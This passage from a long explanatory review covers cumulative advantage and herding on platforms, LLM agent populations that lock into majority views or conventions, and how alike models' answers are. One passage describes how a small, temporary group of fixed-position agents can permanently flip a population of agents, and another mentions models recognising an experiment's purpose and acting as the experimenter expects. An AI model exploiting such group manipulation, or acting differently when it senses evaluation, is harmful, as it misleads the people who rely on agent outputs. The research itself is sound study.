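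Early luck seems to matter most for whether a project gets started at all. Van de Rijt and his co-authors concluded that cumulative advantage alone may not be able to produce runaway inequality among people of similar merit. Because they gave the gifts at random among projects that were equally good on average, their experiments could show luck separating equals but not an inferior option winning. Watts told Yong that these systems are simple compared with careers or financial markets, where nobody can hand out early success at random.

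### Counts that barely matter

The inconclusive petition result led to a larger test. In *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior* (van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues, 2016), the researchers wrote 400 petitions about economic inequality, covering four tax proposals for each of the 50 U.S. states, with a moral and an economic version of each proposal. Each petition started with 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures from a pool of 60 students and staff who supported all the petitions.

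| Signatures at the start | Average signatures added by others, without repeat signers |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.47 |
| 23 | 0.51 |
| 41 | 0.62 |
| 59 | 0.81 |

Petitions that started with more signatures attracted more new ones, but van de Rijt and colleagues calculate that it took about 150 starting signatures to bring in one extra. This effect is statistically significant only when repeat signers are excluded, one of whom signed 321 of the 400 petitions. A petition's content mattered more than its number of starting signatures. Asking for a millionaire tax instead of a higher capital gains tax brought in 0.37 more signatures, about as much as 60 extra names at the start.

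The effect was weak partly because of the experiment's design. A popular petition normally reaches Change.org's home page, and its signers forward it to friends. The researchers kept every petition below the home page threshold, and their volunteers did not spread the word, so only the signature count could influence visitors. Van de Rijt and colleagues expect the effect to be much stronger when home page exposure and sharing among friends are included.

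An experiment on GitHub, where programmers publish code and can star projects to show approval, found no effect from adding stars. For *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026), researchers added a small or a larger number of stars to some of 622 Python software packages and left the others alone. One month later, the median number of downloads did not differ significantly between the groups, and the added stars had not attracted more stars.

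A median would not reflect a rare package that took off, but the researchers also compared averages. Among packages that actually received at least 20 stars, the estimated gain in downloads was larger, though still not significant. Programmers often install a package by name because a colleague or a tutorial recommended it, and may never look at its stars. Downloads also vary so much between packages that the researchers could have missed a modest effect.

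On most large platforms, votes affect what other users see. *Good Question!* (2026) reports an experiment that randomly up-voted questions on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. An up-vote there encourages the person who asked, but it also changes which questions other users see, and so may attract additional answers. The paper studies this combination of effects in its own right. Experiments with Wikipedia awards avoid it because awards don't affect the order in which anyone sees articles.

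### Lists, playlists and prominent slots

Books reach a bestseller list because they sell well, so their later sales are weak evidence of the list's own effect. The economist Alan Sorensen (2007) estimated that effect with a natural experiment. The New York Times hardcover fiction list reflected sales from some time before, and it occasionally omitted a book that had sold enough to qualify. He found that appearing on the list raised sales modestly for the average book and much more for books by first-time authors. This fits the theory of cascades, in which other people's choices most influence those who know least themselves. Readers can judge an established novelist by earlier books, but a first-time author has none.

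A playlist can have a far larger effect. In a 2018 working paper, the economists Luis Aguiar and Joel Waldfogel estimated that a place on Spotify's Today's Top Hits raised a song's streams by almost 20 million, worth between $116,000 and $163,000. The playlist had 18.5 million followers at the time, so the gain was about one extra stream per follower.

Followers of a playlist get their songs from the same source, just as the café owners all asked the same chatbot. Whether the same song would win if events were rerun therefore depends mainly on whether the playlist's editors would pick it again.

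A company can also use its most prominent positions to serve its own interests. Godinho de Matos, Belo and colleagues used a field experiment at a video-on-demand service to see how strongly price affected demand for films in more and less prominent places on the television screen. They were concerned that a company's choice of recommender might leave customers worse off, even if recommendations usually raise sales.

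### Trials of whole recommender systems

In Barlacchi and colleagues' simulations, recommenders often gave each person more variety while concentrating the market as a whole. For example, four people who would each have bought a different book might all buy the same two instead. Trials on real users have measured both effects.

*How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2019) reports the largest published test in general retail, an experiment on the Canadian website of one of North America's five largest retailers. According to a 2017 draft of the paper, 1,138,238 people visited the site over two weeks in August 2013. About 10% saw a panel of products that people who viewed the same item had also viewed, another 10% or so saw products that buyers of the item had also bought, and the rest saw no panel.

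Sales became more concentrated with either panel, and more so with the one based on purchases.

| Share of all purchases | No panel | Panel based on purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular product type | 2.2% | 5.6% |
| Five most popular product types | 10.0% | 14.5% |
| Most popular quarter of product types | 81.5% | 84.0% |

Individual shoppers, by contrast, did not clearly buy a narrower range. They may have bought more types of product, but similar shoppers explored the same kinds. Most buyers bought only one item in the two weeks, so the experiment provided little evidence about individual variety.

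The panel based on purchases raised the number of items per buyer by about 5%. Slow sellers also sold more, but they gained less than the hits. If a niche product goes from 10 sales to 11 while a popular one goes from 100 to 130, the niche product's share of the two falls from 9.1% to 7.8%, even though it sells more.

The recommender may also have changed which film genre was most popular. Action led among people without a panel, while comedy led among people who saw the panel based on purchases. Comedy's share in the second group was 11 percentage points larger than action's in the first. But only 993 people across the three groups bought a film, so a few purchases could have changed the order.

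Spotify's trial of podcast recommendations produced nearly the opposite result. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) analysed 852,937 subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in 2019, all of them saw a shelf of ten "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the home screen. For about half, a neural network chose the ten based on their music listening. The others saw the ten podcasts most popular with people of their own age group, gender and country.

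Personal recommendations increased podcast streams per user by 29%, mainly because more people started listening. They also made the market less concentrated. Across the 1,000 most popular podcasts, the Gini coefficient was 0.642 with personal recommendations and 0.692 with recommendations of popular podcasts. Listeners also differed more from one another in the kinds of podcasts they played.

But each listener's own choices became narrower. Holtz and colleagues measured this with Shannon entropy,

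H = −Σ s · ln(s)

where s is the share of a person's streams in each of 13 categories, such as comedy or sport. Someone who plays only comedy scores 0, and someone who splits their time equally between comedy and news scores 0.69. The average among people who played any podcast was 11.5% lower with personal recommendations.

Some of that drop could come from new listeners the personal shelf attracted, who may have been less keen on podcasts. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have listened anyway, and it was still negative. The narrowing also appeared in the rest of the app, where the experiment did not change recommendations, but it was only about 3% there, compared with 18% for streams from the home screen.

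| | Retailer | Spotify podcasts |
|---|---|---|
| What the recommender replaced | No recommendations | The most popular podcasts in the user's demographic group |
| Variety of each person's choices | No clear change | Fell |
| Concentration of the whole market | Rose | Fell |
| Retraining during the trial | Every three days | None |

Holtz and colleagues attribute the contrast to different algorithms, settings and measures of variety. The comparison groups seem to matter at least as much. A list of the ten most popular podcasts sends everyone of the same age, gender and country to the same ten shows, so almost any personalised list will look less concentrated by comparison. The retailer's visitors who saw no panel still found products in their own ways, through search and browsing. Lee and Hosanagar therefore measured the effect of having a recommender, while the Spotify study measured the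 effect of personalising one.

Neither trial provides much evidence about how long the effects last. The differences between Spotify's two groups shrank quickly after the trial ended, and some disappeared. That is reassuring about two weeks of exposure, but Spotify soon gave the personal shelf to all its users, so nobody could compare long exposure with none. Spotify also hid the shelf from each user once they played or followed a podcast, which limited how much it could steer them even during the trial.

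### What it would take to rerun a platform

A random boost shows what happens to one item when everything else on the platform stays the same. In a rerun, every item's luck would change at once, and items compete for the same people. Some of the extra donations to a lucky Kickstarter project may have come from donors who would otherwise have supported another one. If all of them had come from the unlucky projects in the experiment, both groups would have averaged 1.8 donations without any gifts, and the gifts would have moved donations between projects without attracting new ones. Competition among the 200 projects in the experiment probably made little difference, because the site had thousands. It matters much more when a change reaches every item or user.

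A researcher also can't tell from a boost's average effect whether it would change the winner. If the top comment in a thread has 100 points and the second has 60, a 25% gain takes the second to 75 and leaves it in second place. If it had started at 90, the same gain would have put it first. To know how often luck decides the winner, a researcher needs to know how close the leading items usually are and how much their scores would vary if they all competed again with different luck.

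Randomly assigning users to a recommender has a different limitation, because all the users still share one platform. The retailer retrained its system on data from the whole site, and 77% of the visitors in the experiment saw no recommendations. Most of the behaviour used to train the system was therefore not influenced by it, so the feedback loop was far weaker than if everyone had seen the recommendations. Spotify's recommendations came from data collected before the trial and never changed, so its trial had no feedback loop.

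The direct solution would be to build parallel worlds inside a real platform. Spotify already sorts its users at random into 10,000 "buckets" for experiments, as Holtz and colleagues describe. A service could combine such buckets into ten separate worlds, each with its own play counts, charts and recommender trained only on that world's users. Spotify had 271 million monthly users at the end of 2019, so each world would have had about 27 million people, compared with 700 in a Music Lab world. Ten worlds would give 45 pairs for calculating U and show whether the same songs came first in each.

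Such worlds would be far less isolated from each other than Music Lab's were. Friends in different worlds talk to each other, radio stations play the same songs to everyone, and a band that is famous in one world tours in all of them. The measured unpredictability would therefore be a lower bound. Another obstacle is that each recommender would learn from only a tenth of the data, so it would probably serve its users less well during the experiment.

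Even perfectly separated worlds would show only whether the winners differ. To find out whether a worse option had won, the platform would also need to measure each item's appeal by showing a sample of users the items in random order, without popularity counts. It could do this without separate worlds if it recorded what each user saw, in which position, and how likely the system was to show it. Ordinary logs of clicks and plays leave out most of this.

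A platform could also use those records to check where Gelastopoulos and colleagues' condition for lock-in, M > d, holds. It would find many pairs of almost equally popular items, randomly show one or the other as ahead, and record what the next users chose. The change in their choices would estimate the marginal majority effect, M, and the random showings without counts would estimate the difference in appeal, d. The single-vote experiments came close to this design, but they measured the boosted item's gain and not its appeal relative to its rivals.

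## Experiments with populations of AI agents

Researchers can restart a population of AI agents as often as their budget allows to see whether the same option wins each time, whereas no company will rerun its platform's history to see whether the same song wins. Herding among agents matters even if it reveals little about people, because developers already use language models to recommend products and grade other models' work, and one model's output often becomes another's input.

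### Music Lab with 13 language models

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Farnoosh Hashemi, Shiyu Ji, Joice Chen and Michael Macy gave 13 language models the same 48 songs. A music generator had just composed the songs, so they were unlikely to be in the models' training data. The researchers ran 17 separate worlds for each model. In one, 1,440 agents chose independently. In eight worlds of 720 agents, each agent saw how many recommendations every song had received so far. In eight more of the same size, the songs were also sorted by those counts. Across all the models, the experiment had 168,480 agents, each with an assigned age, gender, country and taste in music.

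Each agent saw the 48 titles and picked four. It then read their lyrics, with no audio, and decided whether to recommend each song to others. Each recommendation raised the song's count before the next agent's turn.

Hashemi and colleagues measured how far each world departed from independent judgment with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where pᵢ is song i's market share in that world and qᵢ is its share among independent agents. D is 0 when the shares match. If independent agents like two songs equally, a 60–40 split gives a D of 0.02 and a 90–10 split gives 0.37.

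When agents saw only counts, average divergence across the models was about nine times the level in the original Music Lab data. When the list was also sorted, it was about four times that level. With sorted lists, GPT-5 diverged about as much as people did, while Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, diverged more than eight times as much.

The gap between models and people is smaller with sorted lists, probably because a song's position in the list affects people's choices more. In the independent worlds, people strongly favoured songs near the top, while most models picked almost evenly from all 48 positions.

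Unpredictability (U) also rose in every model when agents saw counts. With counts alone, all 13 models were more unpredictable than people. With sorted lists, three of them (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) were slightly less unpredictable than people. All three are reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The eight non-reasoning models were on average more than twice as unpredictable as people.

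Social influence also concentrated the choices of reasoning models less than those of people or other models. With sorted lists, the Gini coefficient rose by 0.19 among reasoning models, 0.31 among people and 0.44 among the other models.

### What the first 30 agents decided

Hashemi and colleagues compared how well a song's share among independent choosers and its share among the first 30 choosers in a world predicted its success in that world. The table shows how strongly the share among independent choosers correlated with the song's final share, and how strongly the share among the first 30 correlated with its share among everyone who chose later.

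| Population | Counts only: independent choosers | Counts only: first 30 | Sorted list: independent choosers | Sorted list: first 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Five reasoning models, average | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Eight other models, average | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.12 | Above 0.99 |

The choices of the first 30 agents predicted success better than appeal did in 12 of the 13 models when agents saw only counts, and in all 13 when the lists were sorted. Among people, this happened only with sorted lists.

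Copying does not explain all of this difference. Agents running on one model agree more than people do even when they choose independently, so the first 30 would resemble later agents without any influence. The first 30 agents also made up to 120 recommendations together, while the median Music Lab participant downloaded nothing, so the early human shares are noisier. Neither point can explain why later Gemma 3 4B agents reproduced the first 30 agents' ranking almost perfectly while largely ignoring what independent agents preferred.

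The self-correction that van de Rijt had found in Music Lab occurred in 15 of the 16 human worlds. In the AI worlds, choices sometimes moved closer to appeal and sometimes further from it, and with sorted lists the average change was close to zero. GPT-5's choices stayed fairly close to appeal throughout, so they had little room to improve, while Gemma 3 4B's started far from appeal and stayed there. Hashemi and colleagues do not rule out correction over a longer run, but people had begun to correct their worlds after about 700 choosers.

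When each agent could read the lyrics of 12 songs instead of four, divergence and unpredictability fell, though the main patterns remained. People also seem to rely less on counts when they can try more of the options.

### More capable models and the human benchmark

Models with higher scores on a general capability index herded less. The rank correlation between score and divergence from independent judgment was −0.85 with sorted lists and −0.55 with counts alone, though the second could be due to chance. Much of this pattern comes from the gap between reasoning models and the others. Within one family, larger models did not consistently do better. Gemma 3 27B diverged more than any other model when agents saw counts alone, and its choices matched appeal much less well than those of the smaller Gemma 3 12B.

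Developers have since released models more capable than all 13. Hashemi and colleagues expect newer models to herd less on a task this simple, but warn that they could become more susceptible again if the tasks are harder or the agents pressure one another.

The comparison with people is much looser than the comparison between models, because Hashemi and colleagues did not give people the same task. The agents read about 150 words of lyrics per song instead of listening to it, which gave them less basis for an opinion and may have led them to copy more. Counts are also evidence of what other people like, so relying on them is more reasonable when recommending a song than when choosing one to download for oneself.

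All the agents in each population also used the same model. Personas varied the agents' stated tastes, but a real collection of agents might mix models that respond differently to counts.

### Groups that hold a view against their own leaning

Agents that state opinions can later change them, whereas a song's recommendations only accumulate. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a majority can still hold a group of agents to a position it would not have reached if it had started evenly split. Each group had 50 agents running on the same model, choosing between two opposing positions. At each step, one randomly chosen agent saw which position each of the other 49 supported and stated its own. The agents had no memory of earlier steps. The study covered nine models and 100 pairs of positions.

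Let m be the lead of the first position as a share of the group, so that m is 0.8 if 90% support it. For almost every model and pair, the chance that an agent picks the first position fitted the formula

P(m) = ½ [tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

where β is how strongly the agent follows the majority and h is its own leaning towards the first position. This is the logistic influence curve from the theory of lock-in in different symbols, with b equal to 2β. A majority against the agents' leaning can last if β is above 1 and

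|h| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) · artanh √(1 − 1/β)

At β = 2, the limit on h is about 0.27. If h is 0.2, an agent picks the position it leans towards 69% of the time when it sees an even split, but only 8% of the time when 90% of the others hold the opposite position. In the second case it joins the majority the other 92% of the time, which is enough to sustain that majority.

Actual groups behaved this way. Groups running on Gemma 3 27B that started evenly split on whether to classify people by self-identified gender or by biological sex always moved to self-identified gender. When 90% of the agents started in favour of biological sex, almost every group stayed there. Gemma groups always ended up favouring renewable energy over fossil fuels, whatever the starting point. Lock-in was possible for more than 60% of the pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% with GPT-5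 mini.

De Marzo and colleagues also added agents that never changed their position and later removed them. On the gender question, 35 such agents moved a group of 50 to the other side, and it stayed there after they were removed. On energy, even 225 had no lasting effect. For some pairs, an added group smaller than 10% was enough. On some questions, an attacker would therefore need only a temporary presence, and agents that pass every test individually could still support the attacker's position as a group.

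The prompt probably made the agents more likely to conform, because it contained only the names and positions of the other agents and gave them no evidence or arguments to weigh. De Marzo and colleagues also turned reasoning off, or set it to a minimum, in the models that offer it. Changing the prompt's wording preserved the shape of the curve but moved some pairs into or out of the lock-in region.

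These settings may also explain an apparent conflict with the song experiment. De Marzo and colleagues found that larger models tend to follow the majority more, though the effect was strong in only one of the three model families they compared. Hashemi and colleagues found that more capable models herd less, but the most capable models they tested reasoned before answering. In both studies, Gemma 3 27B was more susceptible than Gemma 3 12B. Without reasoning, larger models may therefore be better at picking up the crowd's view, while reasoning may help a model weigh that view against other evidence. No experiment has yet varied size and reasoning separately on the same task.

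*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) raises a different objection to prompts that state the majority's opinion. Such prompts resemble famous psychology experiments so closely that advanced models recognise the purpose and may act as the experimenter expects. When the researchers replaced the summary of opinions in an earlier herding study with a round-table discussion, in which agents had to infer one another's views, herding fell significantly and in some versions vanished. The objection matters less for popularity counts, because agents that shop or search on real sites see the same numbers.

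### Predicting a cascade from one agent

In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) found that agents respond very differently to the same proportion of peers depending on how many peers they have. They asked a small open model, Mistral 7B, whether it would share a political post, telling it how many of the accounts it followed had already done so, and repeated each question 200 times. When 2 of 10 accounts had shared the post, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, it shared the post between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. An influence curve treats these two cases the same.

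Baumann and Starnini then built networks of 1,000 such agents and let four posts spread from randomly chosen starting agents. Their measurements of a single agent predicted how far each post would spread and how many starting agents it needed to reach half the network. A simpler prediction that ignored how many accounts each agent followed underestimated the number of starting agents needed for three of the posts.

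On a sparse network where agents followed two accounts on average, the fourth post, which supported a right to own guns, spread more easily than this simpler prediction implied. Agents that followed three accounts shared this post 82% of the time after only one of those accounts had, compared with at most 23% for the other posts. On this network, 1.6% of agents were enough to start a cascade that reached 73%.

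As Baumann and Starnini acknowledge, the full measurements should predict the cascades well because these agents have no memory and see only the post and two numbers. An agent with a long history would need many more measurements. The evidence also comes from one small model. Still, a developer could question one agent thousands of times before release to estimate whether a whole population would tip, which would be hard to do with people.

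### Agreeing on a name

Agents can also converge without seeing a total of others' choices. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeatedly paired 24 agents at random and had each name one of ten letters. Both agents gained 100 points if they named the same letter and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent remembered only its own last five rounds, and its instructions did not mention a wider population. With all four models tested, the whole group came to use one letter.

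The winning letter varied between runs, but some letters won more often than others. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, groups consistently settled on A, because the agents all ran the same model and each already tended to choose it. With other sets of letters, agents running some models showed no measurable preference in their first choice, yet their groups still favoured particular letters.

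The preference came from how agents responded to their history. Given a choice between Q and M, agents running on Llama 3.1 named M 51% of the time in the first round, 49% in the second and 56% in the third. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, named M next 85% of the time. An agent with the mirror-image history named Q only 45% of the time. Differences like this accumulated over many meetings. M is an arbitrary winner even if it wins most reruns, because agents choosing alone did not prefer it. A model's individual preference is therefore not enough to predict what a group of its copies will adopt.

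The size of the minority needed to change the letter a group had settled on depended on the model and the letter. Agents that always named the rival letter could succeed when they made up as little as 2% of a Llama 3 group, but they needed to make up as much as 67% of a Llama 2 group. In the comparable laboratory experiment with people, the threshold was 25%. Llama 3.1 groups sometimes abandoned the weaker letter without any such minority.

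Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may simply be repeating published research. They showed the game's rules to 14 models, and most identified a coordination game and answered that the best strategy after a success is to repeat the successful move. Many also predicted that the players would converge. They add that the simulation's rule of keeping the last successful name makes convergence trivial.

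In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that the models played as if they had only one partner. If every agent had stuck to its first success, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the group would never have agreed. Knowledge of the game also cannot explain why different models favour different letters. The data leakage objection is serious for anyone who uses agents to learn about people, but it matters less for predicting the agents themselves, because they will have the same training when they do real tasks.

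### Traders that ignored the crowd

The clearest contrary evidence comes from *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a Federal Reserve working paper. It repeated a laboratory experiment, replacing the original 32 finance professionals with agents running on four language models. An asset was worth either 0 or 100. Each trader received a private signal that was right 70% of the time, saw the earlier trades, and could buy, sell or do nothing.

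In one version, the price adjusted fully to each trade, so following the crowd was never profitable. In another, the price adjusted slowly, so following the crowd was sometimes profitable. The table leaves out decisions not to trade, errors, and cases where the crowd had no clear direction.

| Price | Traders | Followed their own signal | Followed the crowd against it | Traded against the crowd whatever the signal |
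|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusts fully | Professionals | 46% | 5% | 9% |
| Adjusts fully | AI agents | 61% | 0% | 9% |
| Adjusts slowly | Professionals | 51% | 6% | 2% |
| Adjusts slowly | AI agents | 97% | 0% | 0% |

The agents never herded and the professionals rarely did, so the gap in herding is only five or six percentage points. The agents differed more from the professionals in how consistently they followed their own signals.

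Hansen and Lee also ran a version with a fixed price, which is close to the classic two-option model. Agents followed their signals more than 99% of the time, although following the crowd would have been more profitable in about a third of their decisions. A moving price therefore does not explain the agents' behaviour.

The agents' written reasoning shows why. Most calculated the asset's value from the signal alone and ignored earlier trades. In an example from Hansen and Lee's 2026 presentation, four of the first six traders had bought, one had sold and one had not traded, and the price was 62. An agent explained that after a bad signal it would value the asset at 30 and sell. If it had taken the earlier trades into account, it would have valued the asset at 83 even after a bad signal, so it should have bought.

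*Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) proves that agents eventually herd if they use the rules of probability to combine their own observations with earlier choices. Hansen and Lee's agents avoided herding because they did not combine the two.

| | Song experiment | Trading experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own information | Titles and lyrics, with no score | A signal with a stated accuracy of 70% |
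| Information about others | A running total for each song | A list of past trades to interpret |
| Correct answer | None | Buy or sell, depending on the evidence |
| Compared with people | Most models herded more | All four herded less |

Both results may arise because agents rely on whichever number is easiest to use, which was the count in the song experiment and the signal's accuracy in the trading experiment. Nobody has tested this directly by giving the same agents both kinds of information in both formats.

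Instructions also affected how often agents herded. When Hansen and Lee told agents at which points herding was profitable, the agents herded in 47% of decisions in the slow-price version, and their average expected payoff rose from about 4 to 15 units of the game's currency. A bank that tunes its agents for profit could therefore bring herding back. Hansen and Lee did not study the risk that many firms' agents would trade alike because they use the same model.

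Hashemi and colleagues cite a 2026 test of 23 models by Hussain and Nielbo, in which methods that helped models resist peers that were wrong generally also made them less likely to accept those that were right.

### Mixed groups and networks of agents

Few experiments have put people and AI agents in the same population, but early results suggest that mixing them helps. Hashemi and colleagues describe one by Shiiku and others (2026) in which participants revised stories in a network. Groups made up only of AI agents lost variety, while mixed groups kept a better balance between creativity and variety. In another, by Gaubert and others (2026), opinions in mixed networks ended up less polarised, though the evidence is preliminary. Neither result shows whether people in a mixed group would break a wrong cascade started by agents.

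Hashemi and Macy studied about 32,000 agents on Chirper.ai, a social network made up almost entirely of AI agents, and found signs that the agents both connected with similar agents and influenced one another. These effects are hard to separate in observational data because connected agents may have been alike before they interacted. The network's operator could separate the two effects by restarting the network several times with the same agents and hiding their posts from one another in some runs.

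## Measurements of how alike AI models' answers are

Agents that run on the same model often agree before they see what the others chose. Researchers measure that agreement by asking a model the same question many times, in separate conversations, and comparing the answers. The answers cannot influence one another, so any similarity comes from the model or the question.

### Counting agreement

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, because at each step it assigns probabilities to the possible next words and software draws one at random. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked each of 25 models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times per question. They compared the answers using a program that converts each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. Two texts score close to 0 if they have nothing in common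 and 1 if they are identical.

A model's answers to the same question had an average similarity score above 0.8 for 79% of the combinations of model and question. Similarity scores between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both wrote the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a line of iPhone cases.

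Agreement between models has to be measured differently on questions with a right answer, because two good models agree mostly by both being right. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore used two public leaderboards to count how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models picked wrong answers at random |
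|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. But some of those people may have suited the job badly, and good independent recruiters would have turned them down too.

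### How much agreement to expect

Suppose two models each answer 70% of questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 49% of questions and both wrong on 9%, so their results would match 58% of the time. But if 70% of the questions are easy for any model and 30% are too hard for any model, the results match every time, even if the models have nothing in common.

Jo and colleagues reanalysed the same two leaderboards with an expectation that allows for difficulty. The chance that model j handles item i correctly is

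P = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

where θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the item is, a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the result into a probability. Each answer choice counts as a separate item, so the formula treats a tempting wrong choice as a difficult one. This is the adjustment that removed most of the excess agreement. Some pairs of models even agreed slightly less than expected.

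That result does not show that the models are independent, because Jo and colleagues have to infer a question's difficulty from the models' own mistakes. If every model learned the same error from the same text, the formula would treat the question as hard. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the excess agreement nearly vanished, and it reappeared as they added other companies' models. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline for expected agreement can account for any agreement.

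On Hugging Face, the models fell into two groups that corresponded more closely to who built them than to what they were good at. Jo and colleagues conclude that some of the similarity among these models is real, but they can't tell whether the same is true on HELM. They recommend that researchers decide in advance, with reasons, which causes of agreement count as ordinary, and then report results under several reasonable baselines.

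Open-ended answers raise the same problem. Jiang and colleagues compared their similarity scores with those for pairs of answers to unrelated questions, which average 0.1 to 0.2. They call this only a reference for the scale. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) used a stricter comparison in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, pairing answers to the same question that express different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". These pairs have a median score of 0.70 to 0.72 because they share a topic, length and tone.

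| Pairs of answers | Share scoring above 0.8 |
|---|---|
| Different questions | 0.05% |
| Same question, different ideas | 20% to 32% |
| Same question, all answers in Jiang and colleagues' test of a variety-seeking setting | 61% |

The models do repeat themselves more than the shared question explains, but by a factor of two or three rather than a thousand.

Schaeffer and colleagues also rechecked the best-known example from *Artificial Hivemind*, in which 25 models' metaphors for time appeared to form two groups, rivers and weavers. They had a language model label what each answer compared time to. Of 2,150 answers from 43 of the models that Jiang and colleagues had tested, 90% mentioned a river and only 3% mentioned weaving, though many rarer images also appeared. Answers about time were also among the least varied of those for the 12 topics they tried.

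People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may be faithfully reproducing a human habit. Nobody has collected comparable human answers to check this. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid online workers but suspected that most of the submissions came from a language model.

### Where the narrowing happens

*Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2024) compared human-written Goodreads reviews of 742 books with reviews that models wrote of the same books. A classifier scored how positive each review was, from 0 to 1.

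| Source of the reviews | Books whose reviews averaged above 0.95 |
|---|---|
| Goodreads users | 2.8% |
| Llama 2, before any tuning | 5.9% |
| Vicuna, which is Llama 2 tuned on example answers | 44.7% |
| Llama 2 chat, also tuned on people's preferences | 82.1% |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reached 100% with the same request. These models are old, but the comparison is useful because the first three models in the table share one starting point. On programming problems, the models used a narrower range of methods than humans did, but their solutions ran faster and were more than twice as likely as the average human's to be correct. Wu and colleagues warn that companies whose programmers rely on the same suggestions could end up with the same security holes.

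Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, tested which ideas disappear by asking models from eight families for solutions to climate change, using 64 wordings and 50 repeats. They compared each family's base model, which has only learned to continue text, with versions that had gone through post-training, the later training that turns it into an assistant. The odds of mentioning renewable energy were about 45 times as high in the large post-trained models as in the smaller base models. If a smaller base model mentioned it in 20% of answers, a large post-trained model would mention it in about 92%. Social and political change, alternative economic systems and nuclear power became rarer, although newer commercial models mentioned nuclear power more often again.

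The wording probably exaggerated the loss, since many requests were for the best solution in a single sentence, which left little room for a second idea. A similar test on poverty and homelessness also showed narrowing. Post-trained models mentioned universal basic income more often and landlord reform less often.

Post-training may only sharpen preferences that the base model already has. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) followed four open models through successive stages of post-training. The answers were already very similar after instruction tuning, in which a model learns from examples of requests and replies. Later stages, which reward preferred or correct answers, increased the similarity only slightly.

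They then tuned a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 950 ordinary examples and 30 metaphors that avoided the topics they planned to test. On four of five topics, the tuned model clearly favoured one comparison, which it could not have learned from those examples. Adding one example of the favoured comparison raised its share to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. One example comparing time to a sandwich had no effect, and the model still compared time to a river 48% of the time. It picked up the sandwich comparison only after five to seven copies of that example.

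Fortier and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning can reveal and amplify convergence but rarely creates it. Their evidence is strongest for images and ideas, and their tuning experiment used one small model and five topics. Tone seems to work differently, because Llama 2's reviews were nearly as mixed as people's until developers tuned it.

### The same five drills

When AI models recommend the same few brands, they can determine which companies get customers. In *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for up to five brands in each of five product categories. They repeated every request 40 times with web search turned off. For cordless drills, DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi each appeared in practically all 240 lists, leaving almost no room for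 other brands. Craftsman and Black+Decker never appeared, nor did L.L.Bean among hiking jackets or Braun and Philips among coffee makers.

In *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?*, Żatuchin (2026), who is affiliated with the company Rankfor.AI, tested whether AI systems keep recommending the same brands over time. He put 250 questions about five industries, including business software and consulting, to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity, which searches the web before it answers. Each system answered each question five times in February 2026 and five times in September. The ranking of 50 brands by how often the systems named them barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.994. All three systems named the same brand most often on 57% of questions in February and 61% in September.

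Fifty-five of the questions already named one of the brands, which makes the answers look more stable than they are. Żatuchin also requested the same model versions both times, so the result shows that a model keeps its defaults while it is unchanged, but gives little evidence about what retraining would do.

AI systems' omission of companies is partly unavoidable. *Invisible to the Machine* (2026), an audit of restaurant, café and bar recommendations, mentions vendors' claims that 75% to 83% of restaurants never appear in a given AI system's answers. A city may have thousands of restaurants, so short lists will omit most of them however well the system chooses. Whether different systems omit the same restaurants is more informative than how many each one omits.

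### Shopping agents and list order

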